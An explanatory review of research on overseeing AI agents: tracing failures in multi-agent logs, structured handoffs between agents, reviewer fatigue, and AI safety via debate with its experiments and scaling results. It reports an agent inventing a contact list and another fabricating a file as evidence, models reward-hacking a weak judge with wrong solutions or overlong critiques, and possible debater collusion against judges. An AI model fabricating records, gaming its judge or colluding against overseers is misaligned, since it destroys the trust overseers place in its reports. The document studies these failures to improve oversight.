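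The framework describes three obstacles to tracing a failure. The record may have gaps. It may be complete but so long that nobody can find the step that caused the failure. Or there may be no such step, because several reasonable actions together caused a bad result. Suppose one agent books the cheapest flight to Lisbon, which lands at midnight, and another books a good hotel whose reception closes at ten. Each log looks fine, and only someone who reads both will see that the travellers can't check in.

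A false record can also spread from one agent to another. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which four agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list. The others took the file as proof that the list existed, and the four agents spent four days looking for it, although people kept telling them it wasn't real. Anyone reading one agent's log would have found a sensible reason for its search, and could have seen the mistake only by knowing where the file had come from.

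Short, separate records do make missing information easier to catch. The framework's main recommendation for messages between agents is to replace free text with a form that has fixed fields. In its example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent. The free-text request doesn't mention the departure city or the class of travel, so the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, those two fields are empty, so the booking agent stops and asks. A program can find an empty field every time, and a person can check a form in seconds, but either may miss a field that contains the wrong airport.

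Users of Cocoa valued short steps for similar reasons. Several checked a list of papers before letting the agent use it, so a bad list didn't spoil the later steps. One said that when a chat assistant goes wrong "there's not really an easy way to fix it", because it isn't following any concrete steps.

Breaking an agent's work into pieces also makes it harder to follow as a whole. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the checklist broke the work into the smallest pieces. People caught the most errors with it, but they took the longest and went back to the full log eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the linked text. One participant said the context was "very torn apart". In the third study, every item on the checklist was linked to the full log to address this problem, but people still missed just as many errors.

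Short records are probably worth keeping to catch mistakes within a single step, as long as a person or program also compares the final result with the original request. That comparison would catch the mistake with the Lisbon hotel, which a form passed between two agents would not show unless it had a field for the arrival time. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers a map of what each agent passed to the others, and labelling shared files with their origin. A label on the empty contact file would have shown that an agent had created it without a list to work from.

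None of this helps if the reviewers can't keep up. More agents produce more requests for approval, and the framework warns that tired reviewers start to approve by reflex. It recommends limiting how much each person reviews and slowing the agents down when the workload exceeds that limit. It also suggests tracking how fast people approve requests and how often they overrule an agent. These figures have the same weakness as the count of unchanged steps in Cocoa, since a reviewer who approves everything may have excellent agents or may have stopped reading. To tell the two apart, an organisation can plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewers catch.

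## Does watching a debate help a judge reach the right answer?

People who check an agent's plan or log often miss errors, partly because nothing shows them where to look. In a judged debate, a second model wins by pointing out the first model's mistakes to a judge who knows less than either model.

### The game and its theory

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models. The debaters state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. After training, a developer can use the model's answers without running any more debates.

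The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model trained to win should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

"AI safety via debate" describes an informal test with a photo of a cat or a dog that the debaters could see and the judge couldn't. Each debater could reveal one pixel. In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says the photo shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They go on until they disagree about a single pixel. Alice then reveals that pixel, which Bob can't fake, even though the judge hasn't seen the whole photo.

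Debaters can narrow down a large calculation in the same way. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her counts for the two halves | Half Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
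| 0–99 | 26 | 15 and 11 | 50–99 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 6 and 5 | 75–99 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 2 and 3 | 88–99 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 94–99 |
| 94–99 | 2 | 0 and 2 | 97–99 |
| 97–99 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 98–99 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 99 |

The judge only has to add up Alice's counts and notice that 99 is 9 × 11. Doubling the range would add just one row.

Irving and colleagues use this idea to work out what a limited judge could decide if both debaters played perfectly. In a debate with one statement each, Alice wins on question q if

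∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means she can make a statement x such that the judge H sides with her whatever Bob replies (y). Each further round adds another ∃ or ∀. A fast judge who only checks a proposed solution can handle problems in the class NP. With enough rounds, the same judge can handle any problem in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class. It contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if that takes an enormous amount of time.

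Real debaters don't play perfectly, and the original theory could require an honest debater to do an exponential amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many.

The only formal experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, so it helps to make debaters commit to a claim. But these debaters could only show the judge real pixels, whereas a debater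 who uses words can make things up.

### One adviser or two

A judge may do better after a debate simply because they have learned something about the subject. Researchers therefore compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. In most studies, that answer is wrong half the time. The judge can often ask the adviser questions, but nobody argues the other side.

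In most early experiments, the questions were about a story that only the debaters could read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, found that debates between skilled people helped judges more than consultancy did, but debates between copies of GPT-4 were not effective. In experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), however, human judges reached up to 88% accuracy with model debaters, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested model judges on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

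### People who already have an opinion

Later studies looked at judges who already had a view. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks". GPT-4o played both the debaters and the adviser, and had sources it could cite.

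In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each person saw either one debate or one consultancy.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
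| COVID-19 claims, mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, judges scored ten points higher after a debate than after a consultancy. The gap was 15 points for judges with mainstream beliefs, but about half of that arose because the adviser in the consultancy made their judgements worse. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

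The clearest result may be how much harm a single adviser can do. When a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Among people with mainstream beliefs, 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates.

The 16-point gain in the study by Carro and colleagues was statistically significant (p = .028), but it probably overstates the effect. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, while the consultancy group started just above it. The two groups finished nine points apart, which could easily be chance with 92 people in one and 80 in the other. Two more groups read similar debates before discussing their verdicts with others. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points after the debate, but neither gain was significant. Pooling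 all three groups gives a gain of about 10 points.

The discussions that followed added almost nothing. The researchers did better by sorting individual judges into groups of three afterwards and counting their votes, weighted by confidence. The share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question helped people with a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but p was 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, so the rise is not evidence that the benefit of debate transfers, although they describe it that way. They also report that people scored about the same on the related question as on the one debated, but that comparison was uncertain by about 14 points either way.

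### Models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like models to do the judging. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judged debates with 69.8% accuracy, about the same as the 70.1% for people. When the researchers gave it a persona based on one of the participants, with an age, political views and beliefs about COVID-19, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. But GPT-4o was also the debater, so the result doesn't show that a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. GPT-4o may also have learned some of the answers in training.

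The model judges in the study by Carro and colleagues already knew many of the answers. The table shows their results when the researchers gave them no prior beliefs.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
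| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

The paper's title is a little too strong, since GPT-5.2 did improve. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance, and its accuracy fell by about as much in consultancy, so the problem may be reading one-sided arguments in general. After the debate, every model except Gemma was still much more accurate than the human judges. Gemma's result is worrying because its accuracy ended up close to what guessing would give, though it is by far the smallest model in the table.

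*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used harder tasks and a different kind of debate. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. After two rounds of arguments, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Neither copy has to defend an answer it has judged wrong, which is closer to the original proposal, where debaters choose their own answers. This also makes the comparison with consultancy fairer, because the single adviser in that condition defends its own solution.

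Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect",

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict, and R is the share of solutions deserving that verdict that get it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Debate's gain over consultancy |
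|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are significant, although the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two results could be due to chance. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. This matters for training because rewarding wrong solutions teaches the model to produce more of them.

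The researchers also had judges decide from the solution alone. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic spotted wrong solutions better than this answer-only judge did, and a judge who read the critic's comments scored within three points of the critic. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the answer-only judge.

Those two judges also checked less when they had a critic. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had written. With only five pairs, it is hard to tell whether poor critics or reduced checking by the judges matters more.

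A judge who read the full debate did not do measurably better or worse than one who saw only the solution and the critic's first comment. For judging finished work, a developer could therefore get most of the benefit of a debate from one independent critique, at a lower cost.

### When a debate should help

These results suggest that debate helps most when the judge lacks information the debaters can show. In the early experiments, a debater could quote a passage the judge hadn't read, and debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the whole story. Carro and colleagues think their model judges gained so little because they probably already had the relevant facts.

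The judge also needs a way to check what the debaters say. For example, a critic can give an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through that input. Carro and colleagues reproduce a debate about whether the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One debater correctly says that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replies that a government can't ban something that "doesn't functionally exist". Looking up Concorde would settle this, but participants were told not to use outside sources, so they had to go by which debater sounded right.

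Finally, exposing a false argument has to be easier than making one. This is true in the prime number example, where a lie about the total forces a lie about one of the halves. It is less clear whether this is true when an answer depends on weighing many weak clues. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate follows a single line of argument, while many judgments depend on several kinds of evidence. A debater can summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues aren't sure this works when the pieces of evidence can't simply be added together.

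### Whether judges reward persuasion

A debater tries to convince the judge, which isn't the same as helping the judge find the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), using debates about detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add length, jargon or logical fallacies, or to plant an early impression in the judge's mind that would be hard to shift. The 369 judges read the debate but not the story.

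On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. The effect was statistically significant for the four styles together but not for any single style. The effect may be larger than in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge.

This is good evidence that style can sway people, but not that it favours dishonest debaters. Honest debaters can use the same techniques, and if both sides did, the effects might partly cancel out. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasion can help honest debaters more than dishonest ones, at least when debaters have a text to quote.

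The order of speaking seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, so those two may have been easier. Judges who cited physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. That fits the idea that debate works best when the disagreement narrows to a claim that can be checked.

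Training could make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for winning will learn whatever persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to write solutions to maths problems in one role and criticise them in another, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In early runs, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain real mistakes.

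With the limit in place, debate helped. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as it was at the start. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic, which is more useful than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

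### When the debaters are much more capable

The main reason for studying debate is to oversee models that are much more capable than their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a gap in ability affects the result, using Elo ratings like those in chess. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' is D, the judge's chance of picking the right side is

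1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

Each model had one rating as a judge, another as a debater, and a general rating from a public ranking of chatbots.

On questions about common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but they weren't better at misleading a judge when they debated. This is probably because the same model argued both sides, so a stronger model made the honest side stronger too. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth, ability made little difference to judging or debating. If this pattern holds, more capable debaters won't change how accurate a human judge is.

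Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw the next, until the last was 400 points above the first in general rating. With the best number of steps, oversight by debate succeeded 51.7% of the time. This was the highest rate of the four oversight games they studied, but it was hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other three games.

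The models in these tests were only prompted to debate. Training them to debate could make them better at deceiving judges, or lead them to work together against the judge instead of exposing each other.

Kenton and colleagues' training experiment is more encouraging. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the judge faster, but letting the solver answer the critic offset this. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies, but they didn't train their models to win. The ability gap in the main training experiment was also modest. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the trained model could solve about 75%.
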